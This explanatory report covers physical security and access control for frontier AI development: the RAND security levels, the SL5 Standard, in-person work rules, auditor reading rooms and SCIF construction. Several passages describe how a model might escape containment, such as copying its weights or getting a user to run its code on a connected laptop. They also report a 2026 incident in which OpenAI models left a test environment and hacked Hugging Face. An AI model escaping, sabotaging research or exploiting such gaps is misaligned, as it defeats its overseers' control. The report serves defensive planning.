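# Physical security and access control for frontier AI development

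## What physical isolation is meant to prevent

Physically isolating an AI system means running it on computers that have no connection to the outside world, inside a building that only approved people can enter. Security researchers propose it for frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, and especially for models a company has trained but not yet released.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, proposes security measures for frontier AI models. Under the strictest version, a researcher who wants to run an experiment on a model travels to a building protected by armed guards and leaves her phone outside. She works at a terminal on a network with no link to the internet, and a second authorised person stays with her for as long as she uses the system.

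*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would let an office in San Francisco join a distant data centre's isolated network over encrypted links, as long as the office meets the same building rules as the data centre. The proposal covers training, research and a company's internal use of a model. A public chatbot has to answer over the internet. For that case, RAND suggests a sealed hardware module that answers queries but cannot release the model inside it, though RAND knew of no working example in 2024.

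### What is worth protecting

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that a thief can also strip out the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

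The size of a model's weights makes them harder to steal. Suppose an unreleased model's weights fill 2 terabytes. Nobody could memorise them, and sending them over a slow connection would take a long time. But they would fit on a pocket-sized drive, so banning devices from the room matters as much as keeping its computers off the network.

Algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge that let a developer build a better model, are much harder to contain. Thiergart noted that an insight may amount to a couple of lines of code. RAND similarly notes that a model's architecture can leave "in the mind of an engineer" and that many more employees need to know it. Leaks of this kind have already happened. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) described a hacker who obtained details from OpenAI's internal messaging systems, and Thiergart mentioned a Google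 engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design. An isolated network would have made both thefts harder, but it does little to stop a researcher from sharing what she remembers.

An attacker may also want to damage the model, which doesn't require taking anything out of the building. Someone who can alter the training data or the code can plant a hidden behaviour in the model or quietly make it worse. Thiergart expects this threat to grow as companies hand more of their research to AI systems, because a rival that has already caught up gains little from theft and much more from delaying its competitor. She suggested that a well-timed attack could put a company permanently behind, but that depends on how long recovery takes, and she conceded that nobody knows whether it would take days, weeks or months.

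A designer has to decide which of these losses matter before starting the design. Thiergart and colleagues start from the US government's construction rules for a SCIF, a room accredited for the government's most closely held secrets, and apply only some of those rules. The number they apply depends on whether the laboratory needs to guard only against the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also against sabotage, stolen insights and an AI system that acts on its own.

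### Keeping people out and keeping the model in

Physical isolation is also meant to contain the AI model itself, whereas most security measures are designed to stop attackers from getting in. A capable model might try to escape by copying its weights to a computer elsewhere or by taking control of machines it has no permission to use. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a controlled test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

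Writers often use one word for both aims. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), for example, uses "containment" for controls that prevent either theft of a model or its escape. This makes sense because many measures serve both. Without an outside connection, neither a thief nor the model can send the weights out. A hardware limit on outgoing data also restricts both. RAND recommends a test for theft that resembles an escape attempt. The security team places software beside the weights that tries to replicate itself and contact a machine on the internet, and checks whether it succeeds.

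The overlap has limits, though. A fingerprint reader can stop a burglar, but it doesn't restrict a program already running inside the building, and background checks assess staff, not the model. Containing a model requires attention to what it can reach, what code it can run and who reads its output, and a laboratory with excellent physical security could still neglect all of these.

Thiergart argued that companies should treat AI systems as a new type of insider, meaning someone with legitimate access who misuses it. In her view, no specification can contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but strong containment gives people time to find something better. People who think such systems are far off, or that they won't try to escape, will value that time less, but they still have reason to keep thieves out.

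### RAND's scale

The vocabulary of security levels comes from RAND, whose researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The researchers considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of model weights. The scale does not cover sabotage, the theft of insights or the escape of models, so a high level is not by itself evidence of safety against those threats.

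RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. Several categories are familiar computer crime: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords, breaking the system that checks permissions, or finding a copy that sits outside it. Others cover compromised suppliers and attacks peculiar to AI. Physical isolation bears most directly on the remaining three:

- **Physical access to systems**, with seven vectors that run from a planted device to an armed break-in and a military takeover.
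- **Unusual access to data or networks**, which includes wiretaps, malicious software that crosses an air gap (the absence of any network connection to the outside), and the reading of signals that equipment leaks.
- **Human intelligence**, the recruitment or pressuring of people, with bribes, extortion and the planting of job candidates among its five vectors.

Strong security in one category does not make up for weak security in another. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. A company with excellent passwords is still exposed to someone who can plug one in.

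The experts also estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector against an average technology company with only basic security. For bribery, they gave the most capable criminal groups a 60 to 80 percent chance and the top state operations more than 80 percent. For planting a job candidate, they gave criminals 20 percent or less and the top states again more than 80 percent. These numbers are rough averages of opinion, not measured frequencies. The experts disagreed much more about physical and human attacks than about ordinary hacking, so the estimates are least reliable for the attacks that matter most when designing a secure facility.

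Each security level is meant to counter one class of attacker and includes all the requirements of the levels below it. The table lists the main physical security and access control measures that RAND proposes.

| Level | Attacker the level should stop | Physical measures | Access measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | The guarded data centres of ordinary cloud providers | Access for relevant groups of staff only; a log of who opened the weights and when |
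| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Guards, cameras and alarms at offices; ID readers at secure areas; visitor logs | Weights on servers and never on laptops; hardware security keys; a record of every sensitive action |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path to the machines; frequent sweeps for intruders and planted devices | Access to weights only through vetted software, a server with limited output or an isolated network; two people to approve changes to sensitive code |
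| SL4 | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million | Guards and digital systems on every route, so that even two people together need further approval to enter; no phones, laptops or memory sticks | A record of every entry without exception; a waiting period before changes to the code that handles the weights; reliability checks like those for nuclear-weapons staff |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Several armed guards at all times; frequent, meticulous inspection of devices; no working cameras, speakers, wireless parts or USB ports on isolated machines | Nobody alone with the system; work on the isolated network in person, with outside links only where production depends on them |

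RAND warns that a company at SL2 has no protection designed against its own employees, who are among its biggest risks. Such protection begins at SL3, which also introduces the isolated room as one of three permitted ways to work with the weights. The room suits researchers who need to run any code, but RAND notes that it costs more and scales badly. At SL5, the alternative to an isolated network is the sealed hardware module, which nobody had built, so RAND expects training, and at least the research that needs direct access to weights, to take place on a completely isolated network.

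The SL3 benchmark also allows at most 100 people to run their own code against the weights with restricted output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. The invented laboratory, where 50 of the 100 people working with the model can read its weights, is exactly at the first two limits. At least 30 of those 50 would not be allowed to copy them. Some of RAND's experts thought these limits were still too loose and wanted access cut to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

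RAND offers these lists as benchmarks, not as a pass-or-fail standard for companies. Experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

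### The attacker behind SL5

The SL5 Standard is an attempt to turn that top level into something a company can build. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that includes engineers from frontier AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. The group wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

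The paper assumes the attacker RAND describes, an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. Its expertise is years ahead of anything public, and it uses access that a state has built up over decades. It has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of the attacker at SL4. Such an operation can place an employee and wait, or tamper with equipment before the laboratory buys it, so locked doors are only a small part of the defense.

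Whether anyone would spend that much depends on what the model can do. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company that is close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth more for building their successors than for serving customers. A laboratory far from that point may have little reason to plan for the whole billion dollars.

The document is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026. It concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and specialised hardware, and leaves many other controls to later versions. The acknowledgements name security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, but state that being named does not imply endorsement. It also does not mean that those companies have adopted anything the draft proposes. The draft leaves open whether private vetting of employees can ever be good enough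 against this attacker without government involvement.

The draft gives less detail on containing the model. Its threat model includes AI systems that sabotage research or try to copy themselves out. It treats defences against states as likely to cover much of that danger, and postpones measures specific to misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. A laboratory could therefore follow version 0.1 in full and still have work to do on the model's behaviour.

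### What laboratories do now

Current practice is far below SL5, as far as outsiders can tell. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few very advanced ones starting on SL4 and some much lower. This was her own judgement, and no company states its level publicly. She added that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which RAND rules out from SL2 upwards. Her estimate is more than a year old, and the companies' levels may well have changed since.

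The most detailed account of physical measures at one company is a July 2025 *Financial Times* report on a security overhaul at OpenAI. According to SiliconANGLE's (2025) summary of the report, staff had to scan a fingerprint to enter sensitive laboratories, and projects such as the o1 model ran in compartments that separated teams' code, data and even conversations. Parts of the company's infrastructure were air-gapped. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, called the compartments "information tenting" and said the scanners controlled access to offices.

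The later articles draw on the *Financial Times*, so they amount to one confirmation rather than several. The newspaper's sources were several people close to OpenAI, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI's spokesperson told the newspaper that the company was "investing heavily" in security, and the company denied that it was responding to a particular breach. But the statement in City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* does not confirm the scanner or the air gap. The measures are best treated as credibly reported to be in force, based on anonymous testimony.

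According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying*, OpenAI keeps internal systems offline unless someone approves a connection. SiliconANGLE likewise mentions a "deny-by-default" rule for internet access. Such a rule differs from an air gap, which has no connection to open, because whoever controls the setting can allow access. OpenAI seems to have had some of each, so it is at most partly isolated.

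The physical measures only partly address the stated motive. OODA Loop reports that the work began in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Anyone can attempt this through a public service, and a fingerprint reader on an office door does not prevent it, so physical isolation protects against distillation only until the model is released.

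The Decoder has also covered OpenAI's suggestions for secure AI infrastructure, which include round-the-clock monitoring of data centres, bans on storage media and perhaps remote "kill switches". These are proposals and don't show that OpenAI's own data centres have such measures.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced further changes in August 2026 that had more to do with containing a model than with controlling physical access. According to a statement on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu's office, OpenAI said it already monitored for risky actions wherever its Astra model worked as an agent, including in training, and was still introducing isolated testing environments. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs its response to dangerous capabilities.

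The main evidence for comparing companies concerns their written commitments. Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The grades cover risk management as a whole, so they are weak evidence about physical security, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its document. The frameworks are also hard to enforce. A California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but it is still unclear what counts as a violation, and many frameworks commit a company only to "developing" a safeguard at some later date.

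## Deciding which work must be done in person

A designer should decide which work must be done in person before planning walls and locks, because that decision determines how many people every later measure will burden. Everyone who has to come in needs a desk, a pass and a search at the door. Some also need extensive vetting. The SL5 Standard (Thiergart and colleagues) lets people enter a Red Zone, an area where staff may handle protected AI information, without an escort only if they have passed the strictest of five levels of background checks. Bringing 400 more people into a Red Zone therefore means 400 more checks at that level, or a great deal of escorting.

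A lab has three obvious options. A weights-only rule requires people to be on site only for direct work on the model weights. A network rule extends this to all work on the isolated network, including conversations with the model. An all-research rule requires all researchers to work on site. The choice depends on what each task exposes when done remotely, and on how much working on site would reduce that exposure.

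### What each task exposes

Copying the weights is the easiest case for requiring work in person. If an employee can copy them over a remote connection, that employee, or anyone who takes over their laptop, could steal the whole model without entering the building. If copying happens only inside the building, onto encrypted drives that guards can count, a thief has to come in or recruit someone who does. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues already requires physical drives for large transfers between sites that hold weights, so someone has to be there for those transfers anyway.

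The case for working in person is less clear-cut when researchers read the weights without copying them, because a researcher in the same room as the machines can plug something into them. A remote session can also go through the limited-output server that RAND accepts at SL3. But the laboratory doesn't know who else can see the screen in a researcher's flat, and the laptop there probably also has internet access.

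Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, changes the model, so sabotage matters as much as theft. Someone with a stolen account could train in a hidden behaviour or train out the model's refusals. If fine-tuning must be done on site, a stolen password is not enough, and each change is tied to a person whom the guards admitted. This does little to stop a malicious employee, who can submit poisoned examples from an approved desk as easily as from home. A second reviewer can catch those examples and could work remotely.

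Interpretability research, the study of what a model computes internally, needs the most direct access to the model. Researchers look at weights, at activations (the intermediate numbers a model produces as it runs) and often at gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would alter the result. A thief could hide stolen weights in such a large stream of legitimate research data. Working on site helps a lot, because a researcher there can look through as many activations as she likes provided that none of them leave. A remote researcher needs either a high-bandwidth connection, which a thief could also use, or a low-bandwidth one, which makes exploratory work very slow.

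Allowing people to converse with an unreleased model remotely carries a security risk, even though it requires no access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because a rival can use them to distil or reverse-engineer the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's companion to its report on weights, notes that researchers have already extracted one component of OpenAI models, the embedding matrix, through ordinary query access. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about how much further such extraction could go.

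Remote conversations could also let a model escape. If its replies include code and arrive on a laptop with an internet connection, a model that tried to escape would need only a user willing to run that code. When the user works inside the secure facility, the code arrives on a machine with no outside connection. A laboratory concerned about containment as well as theft should therefore hesitate to treat conversation as safe to do remotely.

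Research code usually contains no weights, but it does contain the methods. When people work on it on a home laptop, copies end up in backups, notebooks and chat logs that the laboratory may not know about. Doing the work on site prevents those copies but has no effect on leaks through AI coding assistants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with access to the whole codebase can reveal a restricted method to an unauthorised colleague by suggesting it.

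Discussions of results are even harder to protect. A remote call passes through headsets, laptops and rooms that nobody has checked. A soundproof room without phones protects a conversation well while it lasts, but participants can still repeat what they heard after they leave.

### Where the SL5 Standard puts each task

Thiergart and colleagues divide the work by whether it needs direct access to the weights. Training, inference (running the model to get answers), fine-tuning and interpretability take place in Weight Enclaves, the inner parts of the isolated network. Prototyping happens on the wider isolated network, where less dangerous models can also run. Experiments that AI models design and run themselves happen there too, on confined machines with few privileges. Every machine and terminal on the isolated network, including the enclaves, must be inside a Red Zone, so under the draft,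 any work that uses this network must be done in person.

People do little work inside the enclave. The draft bans interactive coding there and requires every program to pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it can run next to the weights. An interpretability researcher would write her analysis on the wider network, wait for approval, send the program in and get a limited result back. The draft also lets systems on the wider network send queries to the model across the boundary, so she could study the weights without ever working in the building that holds them.

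In RAND's isolated room, by contrast, researchers can run any code. RAND relies on the room to stop the results from leaving. Thiergart and colleagues restrict the code as well, because they assume an attacker who may already have a recruit or a tampered machine inside. Their caution seems right for that attacker, but it will hurt interpretability in particular, because exploratory research involves many small changes to a program and each change would need approval. They concede that they don't yet know whether hardware checks on what code may run are feasible for such work, or even for ordinary training.

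In-person work can take place at more than one site. Each Weight Enclave has to stay within a single facility, but a distant office, like the one in San Francisco mentioned earlier, can join the wider network if it is built as a Red Zone. This makes the network rule much easier to accept, because people would commute to an office rather than move to a remote compound.

The draft bans cameras, microphones and video conferencing from every Red Zone, so colleagues in the Red Zones of two distant offices cannot speak to each other from inside. The draft does not discuss this drawback. Colleagues can write to each other over the network, or one of them can travel. If neither is convenient, they will be tempted to step outside and use an ordinary phone, which is the leak that the offices are supposed to prevent. A laboratory should therefore put people who need to talk every day in the same building,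 even if the network would allow them to work apart. Offices abroad raise a further problem, since Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen people in other countries to an equivalent standard.

### Why a rule for weights does not protect methods

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and set out five security levels for algorithmic insights, aimed at the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. They list 44 attack vectors. Of these, 38 come from the earlier report and six are new:

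- drawing an insight out of an employee in a seemingly innocent conversation
- learning it from someone who has left the company
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding a recording device inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets

The first five involve talking, listening or looking, and can succeed without any intrusion into the laboratory's network. They barely matter for weights, because 2 terabytes is too much data to convey in those ways, but an insight may be short enough to explain in a half-hour call.

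Some of these attacks are easy. The report cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking at screens and desks. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and 49 percent took less than 15 minutes. The experiment shows how little ordinary offices protect what is on display. It doesn't show how often a spy would get a usable training method, because the companies were not AI laboratories and any sensitive information counted as a success. Some ways of listening are more unusual. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of everyday objects, such as a crisp packet, that vibrated as people talked.

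If only work with model weights must be done in person, a researcher can run her experiment on site and write up the results at home. The rule also doesn't cover training recipes, which may exist as code, in documents and in their developers' memories.

Of the insight levels, only 4 and 5 restrict where staff work. Level 3 requires staff to use company-managed devices but lets them use those devices anywhere. Level 4 allows remote work only from approved fixed locations, which rules out cafés and hotels but might still allow a home office that the company has inspected. Level 5 bans remote work on protected insights. It also limits discussion of them to approved places, restricts travel, and includes on-site living quarters.

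Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a given level of protection would take, but they don't say that any company should adopt level 5. They accept that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights. Such a company could consistently choose the weights-only rule, as long as its managers understand that they are accepting the loss of some methods.

That may be a sensible trade-off for methods that won't stay secret anyway. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to estimates that the report cites. At that pace, rivals will soon discover or surpass many insights on their own, so it is hard to justify an inconvenient working arrangement that protects a method for a few weeks. The inconvenience is easier to justify for an insight that would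 help a rival through several generations of models. The in-person requirement could be set for each project and lapse when the project's results lose their value.

Bringing people together can also make leaks worse. The report's main way to protect insights is to compartmentalise teams, as OpenAI reportedly has, so that no employee knows everything. Researchers who share a building, a canteen and a security queue will talk, and each may end up knowing more. Requiring all research to be done in person without compartments could therefore increase what a spy learns from one recruit.

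The experts disagreed about the most demanding physical measures, such as shielded and soundproof facilities. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that these facilities were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential for defending against states. Both groups largely agreed that the measures are expensive and the threat is real, so their dispute was about how much the insights are worth. The panel also included few people who would have to work under these rules. Only one participant was listed as an expert in AI research, compared with four in security engineering and three in human intelligence attacks.

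### The three rules in an invented laboratory

The invented laboratory has 500 research staff. Of these, 100 work with its unreleased model, and 50 of those 100 can read the 2 terabytes of weights. Suppose the other 400 work on older models, data and tools, and never need the isolated network.

| Rule | Work that requires presence | Staff who must come in | Staff who may work elsewhere | What remains exposed |
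|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights-only | Copying and reading weights, fine-tuning, interpretability | 50 | 450 | Conversations with the model, and all research code and discussion |
| Network | The above, plus conversing with the model and writing code or discussing results that concern it | 100 | 400 | Methods that the other 400 develop, and whatever the 100 say outside |
| All-research | Every research task | 500 | 0 | Whatever anyone remembers and says outside |

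The figure of 100 is the least certain of the three. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, and some of the other 400 surely write such software. If half of the 400 do, their work has to move onto the isolated network, and the number who must come in rises from 100 to 300. The laboratory needs to sort its projects by sensitivity before it can work out how many desks it needs.

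A network rule also separates more colleagues from each other than a weights-only rule does. With 50 people inside and 450 outside, there are 22,500 pairs with one person on each side. With 100 inside there are 40,000, and with 300 inside there are 60,000. Most of those pairs will never speak, but when one does, the person inside must remember what the other isn't allowed to know. A network rule therefore needs clear instructions about what staff may tell colleagues outside. Under the all-research rule there are no such pairs, and the boundary is instead between staff and their families, friends and former colleagues.

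For the invented laboratory, a weights-only rule would be a reasonable defence against criminals who want to steal the model, but a poor one against a model that might try to escape, because 50 people would still be interacting with it from internet-connected machines. The network rule removes that escape route but requires those 50 people to work on site as well. It is the better default for any laboratory that takes containment seriously. The all-research rule makes sense only if the methods are worth more than the model and the laboratory is prepared to enforce compartments too.

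### Letting outside auditors in

External auditors complicate all three rules because they may need as much access as the most trusted employees but work for somebody else. In a 2024 opinion piece, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed that auditors work in guarded, soundproof and shielded reading rooms modelled on SCIFs. Auditors would hand over their phones and belongings at the door and have full access to the model inside.

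The proposal begins with two leaks. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral leaked, apparently through an employee of another company that Mistral had shared it with. Meta's LLaMA model appeared on the message board 4chan a week after Meta announced that it would release the model gradually to researchers. The three researchers acknowledge that neither leak came from an audit, but in both cases the developer had given outsiders a copy of the weights.

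Volkov and colleagues argue that a developer who only lets auditors send queries to the model will get a bad audit. Queries alone don't reliably find the inputs that make a model misbehave, and interpretability work is almost impossible without gradients. A reading room gives auditors deep access without giving them a copy of the model. Volkov and colleagues believe that such rooms would be cost-effective in universities and cities with many AI companies, but they give no figures. They ask whether working in one would cut an auditor's productivity by 20 percent or by a factor of ten, and leave the question to later work.

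A less strict alternative to requiring auditors to work on site is a locked-down laptop. It has no USB port, printer connection or video output, and its operating system does little more than check the user's identity and connect to the company's research system. The auditor can therefore take away only what the screen shows. The company can also watch for unusual activity and lock the machine remotely.

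That protects weights well but insights poorly. Someone who photographed a screen of 5,000 characters every second would need almost 13 years to capture the invented laboratory's 2 terabytes. If a program displayed the weights as dense visual patterns at 1 megabyte per second, the theft would take 23 days, so the company must also control what the laptop can display. One photograph may be enough to steal an important training method. The laptop therefore suits an auditor who needs to examine weights but not the secret code behind them.

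More recent work tries to match the precautions to the type of audit. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence institute RUSI, distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box evaluators can only query the model. Grey-box evaluators also get partial information about its internals, or permission to fine-tune it. White-box evaluators see everything, including weights and training data. The report includes a matrix that rates the severity of seven risks for each of six types of access, such as queries, model internals and training data. The risks include model theft, stolen credentials and accidental exposure.

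Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts, including people from frontier laboratories, and Google supported the project. They present the ratings as indicative and expect them to change. They also note that there is no agreement on the minimum access an evaluation needs. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for sufficient access without defining what that means in practice. A laboratory therefore has no agreed standard for deciding which auditors should work in its reading room.

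A laboratory can apply the rule it has chosen for its own staff to outside evaluators. Under a weights-only rule, black-box evaluators could work from their own offices, while white-box evaluators would work on site. The laboratory would need to decide case by case on fine-tuning by grey-box evaluators, since they can submit examples without seeing the weights. Under a network rule, even black-box testing of an unreleased model should happen on site, because otherwise outsiders would have easier access to the model than the laboratory's own researchers.

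Under the SL5 draft, any visitor without the highest level of vetting needs a continuous escort, and the laboratory must log everything the visitor does. If the visitor is an evaluator, a company employee would therefore be watching the person who is there to check the company. The escort could learn which tests the evaluator runs and which ones she never thinks of, and the company could prepare its next model accordingly. One remedy is to let the escort see the evaluator but not her screen, and to give the detailed logs to a third party. Because an audit is of little use if the company can anticipate it, this is worth doing even though it weakens the protection of the model a little.

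When evaluators work inside a laboratory for months instead of visiting for a single test, the laboratory can vet them like employees and no longer has to escort them. But they add to the number of people with access. The invented laboratory is already at RAND's SL3 limit for people who work directly with the weights, so if ten resident evaluators received the same access, ten employees would have to give theirs up. Hurel and colleagues also list access persistence among their seven risks. In a physical facility, that could be as simple as a pass that still opens the door after the evaluation ends.

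### How exceptions wear the rule down

Rules that require people to work in person are easy to relax for good reasons. For example, a training run might fail at three in the morning when the only engineer who understands it is at home an hour away, or a researcher might break her leg two weeks before a launch. Someone may then open a remote connection that nobody closes after the emergency.

The work that staff do outside the secure area can also expand gradually. They may at first take home only a summary of results, then the charts, and later some samples of the model's answers. After a year, half of the protected work could be happening outside, even though nobody formally changed the rule.

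Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list misconfigured systems and forgotten extra copies of sensitive data among their attack vectors. Their experts thought that even amateurs could exploit misconfigurations. One form of misconfiguration is a security policy that a company has announced but never put into effect.

At level 5, the report allows no exceptions to strict operating rules, even when systems are down. This is consistent, but staff will follow the rules only if the laboratory has planned for emergencies. Engineers who cannot reach a failing system have a strong incentive to build a hidden way in. Keeping a qualified engineer in the building at all hours removes most of that incentive, and the laboratory should budget for this as part of the rules.

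At less extreme levels, exceptions should expire automatically. Suppose the invented laboratory adopts the weights-only rule and grants five exceptions a month. If each expires after a month, five are open at any time, but if none expires, 60 are open after a year, more than the number of people the rule covers. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend temporary administrator privileges that the system removes automatically, documented approval for every temporary exception to the access lists, and regular checks that those lists match the actual settings of accounts and doors.

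Several other checks would show whether people are following the rule:

- **Comparing sessions with door records.** If an account is active on the isolated network while its owner is not in the building, either someone else is using it or there is a connection that shouldn't exist.
- **Unannounced inspections.** The report recommends random checks of desks, devices and the handling of sensitive material.
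- **Searching ordinary systems for protected material.** Code names, charts or model outputs in the everyday chat system show that work has moved outside.
- **Compulsory holidays and rotation of duties.** The report includes these at level 4, because irregularities tend to surface when the person who normally runs a system is away.

A drop in attendance can also be a sign that work has moved elsewhere. If the 50 people in the invented laboratory who can read the weights spent 30 hours a week inside in March and only 12 in September, while the number of experiments stayed the same, they are more likely to be doing some of the work somewhere else than to have become more efficient.

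## Building the room and controlling its entrances

A company that wants a secure building for AI work can start from existing US government rules. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies, and its directive *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), usually called ICD 705, requires all their SCIFs to meet the same physical and technical standards. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) give the details, including wallboard thickness and the number of steps in a motion-sensor test. The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, builds on these rules and tightens several of them for AI.

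### From the fence to the wall

The outermost layers exist mainly to give guards an early warning. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center uses the term "security in depth" for anything that makes guards more likely to detect an intruder before he enters the SCIF. Examples include a fenced compound with controlled gates, a building with its own access controls, a ring of alarmed offices around the room, and a compound with a dedicated response force. Inside the United States these layers are optional, but a site with at least one may be allowed lighter walls and a slower alarm response. Thiergart and colleagues include these layers in every design and want them considered when the company chooses its site.

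Someone arriving at the invented laboratory might pass through a gate, a staffed lobby and a corridor of ordinary offices before reaching the Red Zone. The offices would be a Black Zone, an area with no network path to protected information. The canteen, phone lockers and internet-connected laptops belong there. Putting both kinds of zone in one building is convenient, but it means that someone with a phone can legitimately stand right outside the Red Zone's wall. The wall therefore has to block voices and radio signals as well as intruders.

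A Red Zone needs an unbroken enclosure on all six sides. The standard wall in the US specifications has three layers of wallboard, each five-eighths of an inch thick, on metal or wooden studs, with acoustic filling between the studs and sealant along the top and bottom. Builders must finish it from the true floor to the true ceiling, because a wall that ends at a suspended ceiling leaves a gap that sound or a person can get through. If secret material is kept outside safes and there are no outer layers of security, the wall also needs steel mesh or half-inch plywood. Where the specifications require five minutes of resistance to forced entry at sites abroad, they refer to these two stronger walls. A vault has at least eight inches of reinforced concrete.

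People outside a room with an acoustic rating of Sound Group 3 can faintly hear loud speech but can't make out the words. Conference rooms with amplified speech require Sound Group 4, at which even a brass band would be faint or inaudible from outside. Thiergart and colleagues accept either rating. Both ratings are based on what an unaided human ear can hear, though, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center states that they are not meant to defeat deliberate technical interception.

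Some of those technical attacks need a line of sight, which is a good reason to do without windows. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, describes one such attack. In 2020, researchers pointed a telescope at a hanging light bulb hundreds of metres away and recovered a conversation from tiny changes in its brightness. Under the US specifications, builders need only minimise windows, and add alarms and forced-entry protection to those within 18 feet of the ground. Thiergart and colleagues ban windows unless a safety code requires one, in which case it must not open and must block radio and light. The ban appears under the rules for the outer enclosure, so it seems to allow glass partitions inside the zone.

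Air, water and power still have to enter the room. Under the US specifications, any duct opening larger than 96 square inches, roughly the size of a dinner plate, needs steel bars or a grille, unless one side measures less than six inches. The duct also needs an access port for checking that the bars are still in place. Electricity should enter at a single point, and pipes that serve other parts of the building should not cross the room.

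The easiest time to hide a microphone in a wall is before the wallboard goes up, so the National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires an approved construction security plan before anyone awards the building contract. The plan can include identity checks and random searches of workers, and the drawings also need protection. A laboratory that buys a finished building would have to open the walls to be sure of what is in them.

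### Alarms and the time they buy

An alarm helps only if guards arrive before the intruder has finished. The US specifications allow guards 15 minutes to respond when all secret material is locked in approved safes (closed storage). When material remains accessible outside safes (open storage), guards have 5 minutes, or 15 if the site has outer layers of security. Thiergart and colleagues set 5 minutes for open storage and don't mention the longer allowance.

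A working AI data centre is almost unavoidably open storage, because staff can't lock running racks of processors in a safe at night. A room of terminals that store nothing could count as closed storage if staff lock up their papers and removable drives. The laboratory could then concentrate the guards who can respond fastest on the building that holds the weights.

Even a five-minute guard response can be too slow. Suppose an intruder needs five minutes to break through the wall, and the only sensors are inside the room, where the US specifications normally put them. The alarm sounds when he breaks through, and he then has five minutes alone with the servers, easily enough to pull out a drive. If a sensor on the fence had detected him two minutes before he reached the wall, the guards would have arrived two minutes before he broke through. This earlier detection is the practical value of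 security in depth. A 15-minute response would be a poor choice for a room that holds model weights, because it would give an intruder even longer with the servers.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires a motion-sensor test in which someone takes four steps at one step per second, pauses for three to five seconds and repeats the walk throughout the room. The alarm must go off in at least three of every four trials. A door sensor must react before the door has opened by more than the door's thickness. Sites repeat the alarm tests every six months. If a sensor fails, it must trigger a continuous alarm. A technician must begin repairs within four hours, and cleared staff must occupy the room until the system works again, unless the accrediting official has approved another procedure.

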